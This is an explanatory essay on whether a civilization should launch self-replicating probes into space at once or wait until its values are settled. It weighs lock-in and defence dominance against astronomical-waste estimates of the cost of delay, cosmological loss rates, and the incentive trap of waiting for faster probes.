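# Expanding into space quickly or waiting until values are settled

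## What is being decided and why a launch is hard to undo

One question in the ethics of the long-term future is when a civilization that can send self-copying spacecraft to other stars and galaxies should do so. Writers call these craft von Neumann probes, or just probes, after the mathematician John von Neumann, who studied machines that build copies of themselves. The philosopher William MacAskill observes in *How to make the future better* (2025) that almost all the resources anyone will ever use lie outside the solar system. Space is also expanding, so the reachable universe, meaning everything a craft leaving now could ever get to, shrinks slightly each year.

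A civilization might have a working launcher and probes ready to launch this year, but nobody is sure what the probes should build once they have copied themselves. One party wants the galaxies full of people living much as their grandparents did. Another wants computers running as many happy minds as the matter allows. Many citizens suspect that both have missed something, just as their ancestors failed to see that slavery was wrong. If the government waits, it can keep thinking, but it loses some galaxies and perhaps its lead over a rival. If it launches, it has to give the probes some instructions, even if only to hold the target and await further orders.

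### What a probe does on arrival

The physicist Frank Tipler brought von Neumann's machines into the debate about interstellar travel, according to *Interstellar Probes Moving Beyond Bracewell* (2026), an article on the interstellar flight website Centauri Dreams. In Tipler's scheme, a probe reaches a star, studies what is there and builds the next generation of probes from local material, so the home civilization pays for only the first generation.

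The probe has to slow down, land on an asteroid or planet, set up a source of power and start extracting raw material. It then builds factories, which build more probes and the means to launch them. What else the factories build depends on the file. In *Capturing the cosmos*, the physicist Jay Olson imagines probes that carry genetic data and enough information to reconstruct human bodies and minds on each new world.

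A single launch is so consequential because spacecraft can copy themselves. In *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations*, Olson and Ord (2021) describe how one actor, by building only the first spacecraft, could release a wave of settlement that spreads in all directions and fills every galaxy on its way. In their model, the wave stops only when it meets another civilization's wave or when the expansion of space cuts it off. This assumes that the builders program their probes to keep copying themselves, though physics would also allow a probe that stops after ten copies.

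No one can build any of this yet. Centauri Dreams' *Building an Interstellar Philosophy* (2025) says that our tools cannot grow as a bacterium can, and that a machine that copies itself remains far beyond present capabilities.

### Eternity in six hours

*Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) gives numerical estimates for an expansion into space. Armstrong and Sandberg, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, were mainly writing about aliens, but their argument required them to design a human launch. They argued that if humans could reach other galaxies with modest means, so could anyone living in millions of other galaxies, which makes it odd that none of them seem to have come here.

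The design rests on two assumptions about technology. The first is that humans will eventually be able to do, under their own control, anything that nature already does. Cells copy themselves and brains think, so on this assumption self-replicators and artificial intelligence are plausible within the next few millennia. The second is that machines can take over any task that anyone can perform, including building more machines, so the size of a project is no longer an obstacle.

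Armstrong and Sandberg estimate a tiny payload, a replicator weighing 30 grams including its computer and manipulator arms. They base this on examples like the acorn, which weighs a gram and is in effect a solar-powered device that builds a large factory for making acorns. Their upper bound is a 500-ton machine that Robert Freitas designed in 1980 on very conservative assumptions.

Getting up to speed is the easy part, because electromagnetic guns in the home system can do the pushing. The probe must carry whatever stops it at the other end, and here the relativistic rocket equation bites:

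Δv = c · tanh[(I/c) · ln(m₀/m₁)]

Δv is the speed the rocket must lose, c is the speed of light, m₀ is the mass before braking and m₁ is the mass afterwards. I measures how much push the fuel gives for its weight. For fusion, I/c is about 0.084. At that value, stopping a 30-gram replicator from 80% of light speed would take a probe of roughly 14 tonnes, and stopping it from 99% would take one of more than a billion tonnes. The type of fuel therefore determines the practical speed, which determines how many galaxies are within range.

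| How the probe brakes | Speed (share of light speed) | Probe mass | Galaxies in range | Launch time, 30 g replicator | Launch time, 500 t replicator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission rocket | 50% | 35 t | 116 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Fusion rocket | 80% | 15 t | 762 million | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter rocket | 99% | 5 kg | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |
| No rocket; the expansion of space slows it | 99% | 1 kg | 4.1 billion | 24 minutes | 754 years |

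Each launch time is how long the Sun would take to supply the energy to send probes to every galaxy in range. The calculation allows for two probes per galaxy at the lower speeds and forty at 99% of the speed of light, where hitting a dust grain of about a billionth of a gram would release as much energy as a grenade. The six hours in the title is the launch time for the fusion version, the slowest of the four.

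Armstrong and Sandberg's plan for collecting that much sunlight is to take Mercury apart. They start with one square kilometre of solar panels on its surface. A tenth of the energy launches material into space, and the rest is lost or used to break down and reprocess the material. Five years later, that material has become mirrors and collectors that orbit the Sun and beam power back to Mercury, which speeds up the digging. The whole planet is dismantled in 31 years, most of it in the last four because growth is exponential. The result is a Dyson swarm, a cloud of independent collectors that captures a large part of the Sun's output.

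Armstrong and Sandberg consider their assumptions about dust and rocket efficiency the weakest parts of their argument. If large dust grains were ten times as common as they assume, getting beyond the Local Group (the Milky Way, Andromeda and their small neighbours) would become problematic. Their 31-year figure has also drawn scepticism. A commenter on *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that most of the necessary technology does not exist, and compared today's researchers contemplating a self-replicating construction facility in deep space to a medieval blacksmith contemplating a gigafactory. That is a fair objection to the dates, but it does less to weaken the claim that launches would take little energy. Even with the 500-ton replicator and fusion braking, each probe would take about four minutes of a full swarm's output,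 and a probe that copies itself does not need a large fleet beside it.

The number of copying rounds in Armstrong and Sandberg's design matters more here than the energy it requires. The home system launches probes directly at each galaxy, rather than having them hop from star to star. Each arriving replicator builds its own swarm and launches probes at almost every star in its galaxy at once. Only about two rounds of copying therefore separate the launch site from the furthest star, which leaves little chance for the instructions to drift or for anyone along the way to reconsider them.

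### Why nobody can easily take it back

Only a faster craft could catch a probe after launch. If a civilization launches probes at 80% of light speed, regrets it ten years later, and sends interceptors at 99%, the interceptors would draw level about 52 years after the original launch and 42 light-years out, ignoring the expansion of space. They would then have to find a small dark object, and do the same for every other probe in the fleet. No craft in Armstrong and Sandberg's design could gain on a probe already moving at 99%. A radio message could, because it travels at light speed, but if it were sent ten years after launch it would not reach the probe until year 1,000, and it would work only if the builders had designed the probe to receive and carry out commands.

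Getting news back is harder than sending it out. Olson calculates that, with fast probes, seven out of eight of the galaxies eventually reached could never get a message back to the Milky Way, so the people who wrote the file would not find out what became of it there.

A decision to hold back is easier to undo than a launch. Olson imagines a philosophy of "no cosmic expansion" that prevails for a thousand years, then falls out of favour just long enough for someone to release one probe. In this scenario, the cosmos ends up much as if the philosophy had never existed.

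If the probes arrive and their settlements flourish, whether anyone could evict the settlers later depends on defence dominance, a condition in which holding a star system takes far fewer resources than conquering it. In *War in space*, Rob Wiblin considers a war between two fully developed civilizations in galaxies 2.5 million light-years apart. The attacker's lasers arrive without warning, but the attacker sees its targets as they were 2.5 million years ago, and the beam takes another 2.5 million years to reach them, so it can hit a star but will miss anything that keeps changing course. Projectiles near light speed can steer as they approach, but the defender can deflect each one with far less energy than it took to launch. An invasion fleet has to brake, and its exhaust makes it visible for thousands of years. Wiblin concludes that whoever takes a galaxy first will probably keep it.

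No battles have tested this argument, and it covers only a defender who has already scattered people and industry into moving habitats. Wiblin stresses that anything clustered around a star or a planet is an easy target. In Armstrong and Sandberg's scheme, a newly landed replicator builds a swarm around a star, so each settlement may be vulnerable at first, for an unknown length of time. The defender's advantage also grows with distance, so the case is weaker for neighbouring star systems a few light-years apart than for neighbouring galaxies.

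*Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill's essay for the research organization Forethought, argues that if star systems are much easier to defend than to attack, their first owners could hold them indefinitely, and the initial allocation would shape everything after. Under "finders keepers", the groups that are most powerful when settlement begins would stay powerful. An auction would do the same for whoever is richest at the time. A committee could allocate systems on principle, but if its principles were misguided, that mistake would last too. Owners might later trade systems or give them away, but the final distribution would still depend heavily on the first one.

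MacAskill grants that defenders have had the advantage before, with castles and then with trenches, and that attackers caught up each time. He thinks this cycle could end once a civilization has invented nearly everything there is to invent. A lasting defensive advantage might also leave the rest of the universe unable to stop a settlement that produced suffering on an enormous scale. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) discusses this worry.

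### Lock-in

The usual word for an event with such lasting effects is lock-in. MacAskill takes his definition from *AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, C. Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. A feature of the world becomes locked in at some moment if its long-run outcome was in real doubt before then, and only a much smaller set of outcomes has any serious probability afterwards. Values are locked in if powerful actors could have ended up with any of many value systems before that moment, but afterwards all hold values from a much narrower range and are very unlikely to adopt any from outside it.

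Under this definition, a society can be locked in while it keeps changing. A civilization stuck in an endless cycle of boom and bust could be locked in. So could one whose rulers are free to change course but never will, a case that MacAskill thinks a definition in terms of "no escape" would miss. A launch can therefore lock something in even if the settlers quarrel for a billion years, provided it narrowed the range of possible outcomes. The definition is also imprecise, because "real doubt" and "much smaller" are matters of degree. In a note to *Better Futures*, Forethought's collected essays, MacAskill admits that the term confused a lot of people while the essay was in draft.

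The first owners of a star might still matter a million years later, even though past empires fell and creeds changed. MacAskill argues that past rulers lost control for reasons that technology may remove. They died, could not choose their successors' values, and could not build institutions that would faithfully carry out their wishes. Digital minds need not age, designers could choose the preferences of new beings, and an AI could enforce a constitution indefinitely while engineers checked it against stored copies of the original.

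These reasons have little to do with space, but much of the argument depends on them. Without them, defence dominance would still fix who owns the stars, but not what the owners will want to do with them, because a secure owner can change its mind. A launch fixes the settlers' purposes only if something else holds their values in place, and the file of instructions might do that.

### What "settled values" could mean

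Our civilization may decide to launch only once its values are settled. This could mean three different things, and one can happen without the others.

"Settled" could mean that everyone, or nearly everyone, endorses the same instructions. An observer could check for this agreement by asking people, but a government can also manufacture it. MacAskill expects that a future dictatorship might need no secret police, because it could design its citizens to approve of it. Olson describes a cruder method, in which a cult reaches certainty by purging its doubters before launch.

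"Settled" could mean that the instructions are in fact good. Philosophers disagree about what would make them good. Some think there are moral facts to get right, while others think good instructions are just the ones people would endorse if they knew more and had thought for longer. On either account, a whole civilization could agree on the wrong instructions, so no vote or survey can show when values are settled.

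Values could also count as settled if the parties still disagree about what the galaxies are for but accept a procedure for revising the answer. MacAskill allows for this when he includes, among the values that might persist, those that contain "a recipe for how they might reflect and change over time". He cites the United States Constitution as an example of values that have lasted for more than two centuries in modified but recognizable form.

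The government's file would differ depending on whether "settled" means agreement, correctness or a procedure. If it means agreement, the government can send the text as soon as the votes are in. If it means correctness, the government has a standard for the text but no date for sending it. If it means a procedure, the government can send the file unfinished, but the file must specify who may amend it, including whether the settlers' own copies get a vote, and each probe must be able to distinguish a genuine amendment from a forged one. Most of the galaxies the probes reach could never send a vote home, so the procedure would have to run locally there, under rules written before the launch.

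## How much a year of delay costs

Writing good instructions for the probes takes time, and resources are lost in the meantime. This loss is usually called astronomical waste. It is enormous when counted in lives or galaxies, but close to nothing as a share of everything within reach. Much of the dispute over whether to expand quickly or wait is about which measure a civilization should use.

### The case for haste

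In *Forecast for the Next Eon*, the Belgrade astronomer Milan Ćirković (2002) made an early attempt to quantify what is lost by starting late. He supposed that an intelligent community tries, other things being equal, to have as many observer-moments as it can, counting the moments of experience of all its members over its whole history. He called this conjecture highly uncertain and used it as a working hypothesis. He then asked how many fewer human lives there would be if expansion were delayed by a century.

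He assumed that humans will one day use all of the Local Supercluster, the large group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, and that settlement would unfold in the same way whenever it began. On these assumptions, the loss from a delay is the energy the stars radiate during it. Together they radiate about a trillion times as much as the Sun, so the loss is about 10^48 joules per century.

The next step is to calculate how much information this energy could process. A computer must use a minimum amount of energy for each bit it processes and erases, and that minimum falls with temperature. At 2.73 degrees above absolute zero, the present temperature of empty space, a century of the supercluster's starlight would be enough for 5 × 10^70 bits. Ćirković guessed that an advanced civilization could use a tenth of that. He divided the result by 10^23 bits, the physicist Freeman Dyson's estimate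 of the complexity of one human being, and arrived at 5 × 10^46 lives lost for every century of delay.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the subject its name a year later. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, quotes an estimate of this size and objects that no known technology comes close to using all that lost energy. He wanted a figure that would survive more cautious assumptions, so he started from the stars:

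- The supercluster holds about 10^13 stars.
- A planet-sized computer powered by one star could perform about 10^42 operations per second.
- A human brain performs about 10^17 operations per second, or fewer.

Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives 10^38 minds running at once. A century of delay therefore means losing about 10^38 potential lives, which Bostrom converts to roughly 10^29 per second. For readers who doubt that a computer could host a mind, he also gives an estimate for biological humans. If ten billion people could live around an average star, the supercluster could hold 10^23, and each second of delay would still mean losing more than ten trillion potential lives.

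Bostrom's brain figure also shows a weakness in Ćirković's last step. Dyson's 10^23 bits measure a person's complexity, but someone who lives for a century at 10^17 operations per second performs about 3 × 10^26 operations. If each operation erases one bit, Ćirković's total falls by a factor of about three thousand, to around 10^43 lives. This doesn't weaken the case for haste, because 10^43 is still enormous. Bostrom observes that with numbers this large, bringing settlement forward by one second would do more good than almost any other charitable act.

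### Why Bostrom puts safety first

Bostrom thinks this is the wrong lesson. Launching late loses some of the lives a civilization could have had, but an existential catastrophe, an event that wipes out humanity or permanently curtails its long-term potential, loses nearly all of them. He concludes that reducing the risk of such a catastrophe by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

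He does not show his calculation, but it is easy to reconstruct. He says that galaxies last for billions of years, so a cautious assumption is that their resources stay usable for one billion years, or ten million centuries. At 10^38 lives per century, the whole future holds 10^45 lives, and one percentage point of that is 10^43 lives. Each century of delay loses 10^38 lives, so one percentage point equals the loss from 100,000 centuries of delay, or 10 million years. If the resources last longer, the tolerable delay grows in proportion.

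The number of lives per century cancels out of this calculation, because a bigger future makes the delay and the catastrophe worse by the same factor. Using Ćirković's 5 × 10^46, or the ten billion people around each star, also gives 10 million years. The philosopher Toby Ord makes the point in general terms in *The precipice* (2020), his book on existential risk: "it is this relative reduction in our potential that matters."

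That holds only if the benefit of waiting also grows with the size of the future, as the benefits of a lower extinction risk and better instructions for the probes do. Suppose a government postpones the launch for a year to spend the money on roads. The roads bring the same benefit however many galaxies there are, and by Bostrom's count, the lives lost to the delay would far outweigh it. By this standard, delay does great harm unless it improves the long-run future.

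### Why the reachable universe shrinks

Bostrom uses billions of years as a round figure for how long resources last. A more exact loss rate has to come from cosmology, and Ord (2021) calculates one in *The Edges of Our Universe*.

Space is expanding, so a flash of light sent towards a distant galaxy has to cross a gap that keeps widening. It helps to measure its progress on a map drawn at today's scale. In its first year the light covers one light-year of the map. Later, when space has stretched to twice its present size, a year of travel covers only half a light-year of the map. If a(t) stands for the size of space at time t compared with today, and c for the speed of light, the furthest point on the map that the light can ever reach is

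R = ∫ c dt / a(t), from now to the infinite future

On the standard model of cosmology, an unchanging dark energy drives the expansion of the universe, and distances eventually double about every 12 billion years. Measured in today's distances, light leaving now covers less ground each year and can never get farther than about 16.5 billion light-years. Ord calls the sphere of that radius the affectable universe. It holds around 20 billion galaxies, fewer than 5% of those astronomers can observe.

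Light that leaves a year later misses the first year's contribution to the radius, which is one light-year because a(t) equals 1 today. The radius shrinks by one part in 16.5 billion, and the volume, which is proportional to the cube of the radius, shrinks by about one part in 5.5 billion. Ord rounds this to one part in five billion, the same rate he gives in *The Precipice*. This amounts to about three galaxies every year. Nothing that leaves here afterwards can reach those galaxies, although telescopes will go on receiving their old light.

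The share lost each year hardly depends on how fast the probes are. A craft that travels steadily at half the speed of light always gets half as far as light would, so the region it can reach is smaller but shrinks by the same share each year. Ord finds similar proportions for any speed from 2% to 100% of light speed, provided the craft maintains its speed. A coasting craft gradually slows relative to the galaxies around it, so it would have to re-accelerate or break the journey into many shorter trips.

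At this rate, a thousand-year wait would put about one part in five million of the reachable universe out of reach, or some 3,000 galaxies out of 20 billion. The loss is 0.02% after a million years and 1% after 50 million. It becomes serious only on much longer timescales. Ord estimates it at about 20% after a billion years and 80% after 10 billion. After roughly 150 billion years, a civilization could no longer leave the Local Group, whose 55 galaxies stay within reach because gravity holds them together.

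### Stars that burn while nobody uses them

During a year of delay, some galaxies move out of reach and starlight goes unused. Ćirković and Bostrom estimated only the second loss, for stars in our own supercluster. How much that loss matters depends on what a civilization can use as fuel.

If a civilization can use only starlight, the light that goes unused while it waits adds noticeably to the loss from delay. A star like the Sun shines for about 10 billion years, so each year of delay wastes about one ten-billionth of its lifetime output. Adding the loss from receding galaxies brings the total to about three parts in 10 billion a year. Small red dwarfs burn for trillions of years, so they waste a far smaller share of their fuel each year.

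If a civilization can convert the matter in stars into energy, the starlight lost during a year of delay hardly matters. Ord notes that stars radiate less than 0.1% of their mass as light, whereas matter spiralling into a black hole releases 5.7% of its mass as energy. His other figures allow a rough estimate. All the stars in the affectable universe emit about 10^54 joules a year. Dark matter and the thin gas between galaxies may be impossible to harvest, but feeding the remaining 2% of matter to black holes would release around 3 × 10^66 joules. A year of wasted starlight is then about one part in three trillion of the usable energy, some 500 times less than the loss from receding galaxies. Ord concedes that nobody knows how to build such a power station, but a civilization that can send probes to other galaxies may well learn.

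A patient civilization might prefer to leave its fuel unused for a while. The minimum energy needed to erase a bit falls as the universe cools, and in 500 billion years the background temperature could be a trillionth of today's. Each joule would then power a trillion times as much computation, unless, as Ord warns, the hardware fails in such cold. A civilization following this plan would need to collect matter before it moves out of range, but could wait to use it.

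### How the estimates compare

Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment, reached a similar loss rate with almost no astronomy. In *Astronomical waste*, a blog post with the same title as Bostrom's paper, Christiano (2013) argues that because the universe has lasted for at least 10 billion years, nobody should expect cosmic processes to destroy more than about one ten-billionth of its value in any one year. Ord's rate is about twice that, so Christiano's figure is not a strict ceiling, but it is close for a guess based on a single fact. Christiano has also used a rounder and more pessimistic figure, about one billionth a year.

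Stuart Armstrong, who helped design the six-hour launch, has estimated the loss at slightly more than one galaxy a year, while Ord estimates three. As a share of the reachable galaxies, the two losses are almost the same. Armstrong and Sandberg counted about 4.1 billion galaxies in range of their fastest probes, so one a year is about one part in four billion. Ord uses a larger sphere, which contains more galaxies.

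| Estimate | Share lost per year | Delay worth one percentage point of risk |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, if resources last a billion years | 1 in 1 billion | 10 million years |
| Armstrong, one galaxy in 4.1 billion | about 1 in 4 billion | about 40 million years |
| Ord, from the expansion of space | 1 in 5 billion | 50 million years |
| Christiano, from the age of the universe | about 1 in 10 billion | 100 million years |

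Armstrong and Ord both rely on the same standard cosmology, so these four figures are not independent measurements. Still, under any plausible weighting of them, waiting a few thousand years would not cause a large loss.

### Whether changing dark energy alters the rate

The standard cosmology treats dark energy as constant, but hints that dark energy is weakening have emerged since Ord wrote. They come from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), a survey that maps millions of galaxies to trace how space has expanded.

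The first-year results, from 2024, depended heavily on a small group of nearby supernovae, or exploding stars. Gialamas (2026), in *Evolving dark energy after DESI*, reports that removing 194 nearby supernovae from one joint analysis eliminated most of the preference for changing dark energy. The three-year results favour a change even without supernovae, when physicists combine them with measurements of the Big Bang's afterglow. *A New Window on Dynamical Dark Energy* (2025) reports that this combination differs from the standard model by 3.1 standard deviations. If dark energy were constant, chance would produce a gap that large about once in 500 tries.

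Whether dark energy is constant is still unsettled. Quanta Magazine's *What Makes Up the Cosmos?* (2026) reports that the Dark Energy Survey's final results do not quite fit the leading theory, but Space Daily's *In March 2025, DESI used nearly 15 million galaxies and quasars* (2026) mentions a result that moved part of the evidence back towards a constant. Lea reported in June 2026 that the expansion is still accelerating (*Dark energy is still accelerating the expansion of the universe*). DESI's next major release is due in 2027.

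By Ord's integral, a signal that leaves next year instead of now loses one light-year of reach in all these models, because the loss depends only on the present size of space. The models differ in the total distance the signal could eventually cover, and so in the share of it that one light-year represents.

Krauss and Starkman, in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing*, give the condition under which that total stays finite. Suppose the energy that dominates the far future thins out as 1/aⁿ when space grows by a factor a. The size of space then increases with time as t^(2/n). If n is below 2, the expansion keeps accelerating and a civilization can draw on only a limited region, but there is no such limit if n is 2 or more. Ordinary matter has n = 3, so if dark energy faded away and matter came to dominate, a probe could in principle reach any galaxy by travelling long enough.

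Weakening dark energy would therefore tend to reduce the loss from each year of delay. If the reachable radius doubled, the share lost each year would halve. If the limit vanished, no galaxy would move out of reach, although stars would still use up their fuel and other civilizations might claim the distant regions first. Ćirković once imagined the opposite situation, in which a civilization learns that it has less time than it thought. It believes its time is unlimited and devotes itself to art and the good life, until its astronomers discover that the universe's expansion is accelerating and it has to start building starships.

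A collapsing universe, by contrast, would set a deadline. Gialamas models dark energy as a field rolling down a slope and finds a 93.8% probability that the bottom lies below zero, in which case expansion would eventually reverse. That probability depends on the model and its starting assumptions, and the best-fitting version falls in the remaining 6.2%. It also doesn't give a date for the reversal. In *Dark energy could be fading*, Schilling (2026) calls a Big Crunch a remote possibility.

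A deadline would have to be very near to add much to the loss from a year of delay. Suppose that everything ended T years from now, and ignore the expansion of the universe. Probes near light speed would fill a ball whose volume grows with the cube of the time since launch, and each galaxy would be useful only from the probes' arrival until the end. Total galaxy-years then grow as T⁴, so a year of delay loses a share of about 4/T. With 20 billion years left, that is one part in five billion, the same as Ord's rate. The yearly loss would reach one part in a million only if the end were within about four million years.

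The DESI results are a reason to treat Ord's number as provisional, but they do not raise it nearly enough to favour expanding quickly.

### What a wait has to achieve

The break-even point follows from the loss rate. Let r be that rate, d the length of the wait in years, and p the chance that the future goes well if the launch happens now. Suppose that the wait raises this chance by Δp. An immediate launch is worth p times the value of the reachable universe, while a later one is worth (p + Δp)(1 − rd) times that value. For waits much shorter than a billion years, the later launch is better when

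Δp / p > r · d

At Ord's rate, r · d for a thousand-year wait is one part in five million, so the wait is worthwhile if it raises p, the chance of a good future, by more than that proportion. If p is close to 1, raising it by one percentage point justifies a wait of up to 50 million years. If p is one half, the same increase is a 2% improvement and justifies up to 100 million years. The change in p has to account for the risk of catastrophe during the wait, and the formula leaves out whatever rivals take in the meantime.

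Ord distinguishes between advancing humanity's trajectory, so that the same things happen sooner, and improving it, so that better things happen. Advancing it by a year gains one part in five billion of the reachable universe, while an improvement can apply to every galaxy for as long as anyone lives there. In *The Edges of Our Universe*, he writes that a year's delay would be worthwhile if it raised the speed of the spacecraft, the chance of reaching the launch safely or the quality of what the settlers achieve by one part in five billion.

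For a government still arguing over its file of instructions, the most important gain from delay is quality. Arguing for a thousand years means losing about 3,000 galaxies. The delay is worthwhile if better instructions turn slightly more than 3,000 of the remaining 20 billion galaxies from worthless into as good as they could be, or make all of them better by one part in five million.

Delay loses so few galaxies that almost any improvement from waiting would justify it. But if a thousand years of waiting made a civilization's values slightly worse, or raised the chance of disaster by one part in a million, the wait would be a mistake, and the lost galaxies would be only a small part of the reason. Ord's calculation shows that the loss of galaxies is too small to decide the matter, but not that people who wait will think better. The choice therefore depends on whether waiting helps or harms.

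According to the EA Forum's entry on astronomical waste, ten years of delay might lose a billionth of all attainable value, while a 0.1% risk of existential catastrophe over the same ten years means an expected loss of a thousandth, a million times as much. The entry adds that most of that risk comes from new technologies, so speeding up technology to launch sooner could easily increase the larger loss while reducing the smaller one.

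### Moral assumptions behind the numbers

All of this assumes that value is proportional to resources, so that two galaxies are worth twice as much as one. If extra galaxies matter less once a civilization has plenty, delay loses even less value. For someone who thinks a single flourishing galaxy achieves nearly everything worth achieving, waiting billions of years loses almost nothing, but extinction is still a total loss. Bostrom allows for a milder version, in which part of what is good, such as diversity, stops growing with population. He thinks his conclusion still holds as long as some significant part keeps growing.

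If value instead rose with the square of the resources, perhaps because some projects need the combined resources of many galaxies, the loss rate would only double. Bostrom's assumption that the future lives would be worth living matters far more. If the probes were going to spread mostly misery, every year of delay would be a gain.

He also gives no priority to welfare that comes sooner. Economists often discount the future at a fixed rate, and at 1% a year, a year's delay loses one part in a hundred of the future's value rather than one part in five billion. Cutting risk by one percentage point would then justify only one year of waiting. At the same rate, a star ten light-years away, which a probe at 80% of light speed would reach in 12.5 years, keeps about 88% of its value. The Andromeda galaxy is 2.5 million light-years away, and over 2.5 million years its value shrinks by a factor with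 more than 10,000 digits. Discounting at a fixed rate could therefore justify hurrying to the nearest stars, but it leaves almost no reason to visit other galaxies.

Bostrom says that his argument is compatible with some degree of discounting. But a fixed yearly rate would have to be well below one part in five billion to leave the 50-million-year figure roughly unchanged.

His totals also give merely possible people the same weight as actual ones, which many philosophers reject. On a person-affecting view, outcomes matter only for people who exist or will exist anyway, so a life that never begins is no loss to anyone. Most of the astronomical waste then disappears, along with most of what makes extinction so much worse than other disasters. Bostrom writes that if nobody alive today will live to use the resources of space, sudden extinction would cut about 40 years from each existing life.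 He puts that loss in the same broad class as poverty and disease, which is very important but not overriding.

The result changes again if some people alive today might live long enough to benefit. Bostrom thinks it would be overconfident to put the chance below 1%, because researchers might find a way to stop ageing within their lifetimes. A person-affecting utilitarian would then care about speed, since people who die of old age before the technology arrives get none of the benefit. About 60 million of the world's eight billion people, or roughly 0.75%, die each year. For someone who counts only people alive today and expects the technology to save them, a 16-month delay would be as bad as an extra percentage point of extinction risk.

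However, that is a reason to hurry medical research, and Bostrom was writing about advanced technology in general. A civilization with probes ready to launch may already have cured ageing, in which case its citizens could wait in good health while they continued to argue over the probes' instructions. If it has not, launching the probes will not cure anyone. Unless its citizens need resources from beyond the solar system within their own lifetimes, even on the person-affecting view they have little reason to launch this year.

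## Waiting for faster probes

Even a civilization that knew exactly what its probes should build might do better to wait, because its engineers could use the time to make the probes faster. Stuart Armstrong made this case in 2013. He advised taking as long as the research needs and then traveling as fast as possible. The argument depends only on the expectation that probes will improve, not on any doubt about values.

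### Why extra speed beats an early start

Suppose one probe leaves today at close to the speed of light, and another leaves a million years later but travels 0.1% faster. By then the first probe is about a million light-years ahead, but the second gains about one light-year on it every thousand years. The second probe catches up after roughly a billion years and arrives first on any longer journey.

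Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, gives the general condition. If L is the distance, v₁ the speed available now, v₂ the speed available later and d the wait in years, the later probe arrives first when

L/v₁ − L/v₂ > d

Let T be the travel time of today's probe and g the fractional gain in speed. For small gains, the condition becomes

T > d / g

If waiting a million years makes probes 0.1% faster, the travel time T must exceed a million years divided by 0.001, or a billion years, for the later probe to arrive first. Armstrong gives this example and makes an exception for the closest galaxies. A civilization that waited would reach Andromeda almost a million years later than one that launched today, since the extra speed would save only about 2,500 years of travel. But a billion years' travel covers only about 0.02% of the volume a probe can eventually reach, so waiting would bring an earlier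 arrival at nearly all galaxies in that volume.

Extra speed also brings more galaxies within range. Olson's *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization* (2022) uses the same rule as Ord, that range is proportional to steady speed, so a probe that is 0.1% faster has 0.1% more range and can reach about 0.3% more volume. For probes already near light speed, this adds almost 60 million galaxies, while the million-year wait loses about 3 million. At this rate, a year's delay gains as many galaxies as it loses if it raises speed by one part in 16.5 billion, a lower threshold than Ord's one part in five billion.

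The gains from waiting shrink as probes approach the speed of light. *Preliminary Notes on Colonizing the Universe* (2026) calculates reachable volume as the cube of probe speed. Probes at 10% of light speed can reach a thousandth of the volume that light can, and those at 99% can reach 97% of it. A civilization whose probes travel at 50% of light speed could reach almost eight times as many galaxies by waiting for 99% probes. After that, further research could add at most about 3% more galaxies and bring forward the arrival at Andromeda by at most about 25,000 years.

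These figures assume that the probe keeps up its speed instead of coasting. In Armstrong's calculations for Sandberg, a probe launched at 50% of light speed travels about 4 billion light-years if it coasts. If it stops every billion years to accelerate again, it travels 86% further, which multiplies the volume within range by more than six. An ordinary probe that makes stops can therefore provide some of the benefit of a better one.

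For probes that never stop, the last fraction of a percent of light speed matters more than the cube law suggests. A probe at 99.9% of light speed has about three times the momentum of one at 99%, so space can expand three times as much before the probe slows to the same speed. *Preliminary Notes on Colonizing the Universe* therefore predicts that a civilization will first send probes at 90% of light speed to the nearer galaxies, and later send probes at 99% or 99.9% to the most distant ones. This order leaves the galaxies that are about to slip out of reach until last, but the loss over a few thousand years is small.

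### The wait calculation

Andrew Kennedy had already studied the problem for a single star in *Interstellar Travel* (2006), which describes an "incentive trap" in which a civilization keeps putting off a voyage because the travellers expect a faster ship to overtake them. Centauri Dreams compares this to A. E. van Vogt's 1944 story "Far Centaurus", whose travellers spend centuries on the way to Alpha Centauri and find that people who left later got there first.

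Kennedy's example is a trip to Barnard's Star, six light-years away. A ship travelling at 150 kilometres per second would take 12,000 years. If the available speed grows by a fraction g each year and the trip would take T₀ years today, a crew that waits t years will arrive after

t + T₀ / (1 + g)^t

years in total. At first, each year of waiting saves many years of travel. Later it saves less than a year, and waiting starts to delay the arrival. Futility Closet's *The Incentive Trap* (2020) quotes Kennedy's result: the best departure is about 635 years from now, with a journey of 145 years, or 780 years in total. A crew that held out for 690 years could make the trip in 100 years but would arrive ten years later than the crew that left at the best time.

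At the best departure date, the remaining travel time equals 1/ln(1 + g), which is close to 1/g. This is the earlier break-even rule for a one-year wait. Kennedy's 145 years corresponds to speed doubling every century, or growing about 0.7% a year. The quotation's 1.4% growth rate would fit if it refers to energy, since at these speeds doubling the speed takes four times the energy.

Kennedy argues that it is irrational to keep waiting for fear of being overtaken, because a crew that leaves at the right time will arrive before crews that leave earlier or later. He also thinks that a breakthrough big enough to justify a longer wait is unlikely, and that leaving earlier may be better if growth changes.

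*Relativistic Generalization of the Incentive Trap of Interstellar Travel* (Heller 2017) uses a much higher growth rate. It compares a steam locomotive of 1804, which moved at about one metre per second, with the Voyager 1 spacecraft, which was leaving the solar system at 17 kilometres per second in 2015. That is an increase of 4.72% a year, or a doubling every 15 years. At that rate, waiting doesn't help once the journey takes less than about 22 years. If the journey would take 100 years today, the best plan is to launch in 33 years and arrive 55 years from now.

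Speed cannot keep doubling near the speed of light, so Heller also ran a version in which the probe's kinetic energy grows instead. For Alpha Centauri, 4.3 light-years away, waiting no longer leads to an earlier arrival once probes can travel at 19.6% of light speed. More distant targets justify waiting longer, until probes can reach 36% of light speed for Sirius, at 8.6 light-years, and 57% for 70 Ophiuchi, at 16.6 light-years. The best launch speed approaches the speed of light as distance increases. Armstrong's advice follows from this calculation when the destination is another galaxy.

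Heller warns that small changes in the growth rate dramatically affect the results. His trend also does not show a long pause in progress. Voyager 1 reached its cruising speed around 1980, and no spacecraft has left the solar system faster since. His probes are also tiny sails that fly past a star, whereas a probe meant to settle has to stop.

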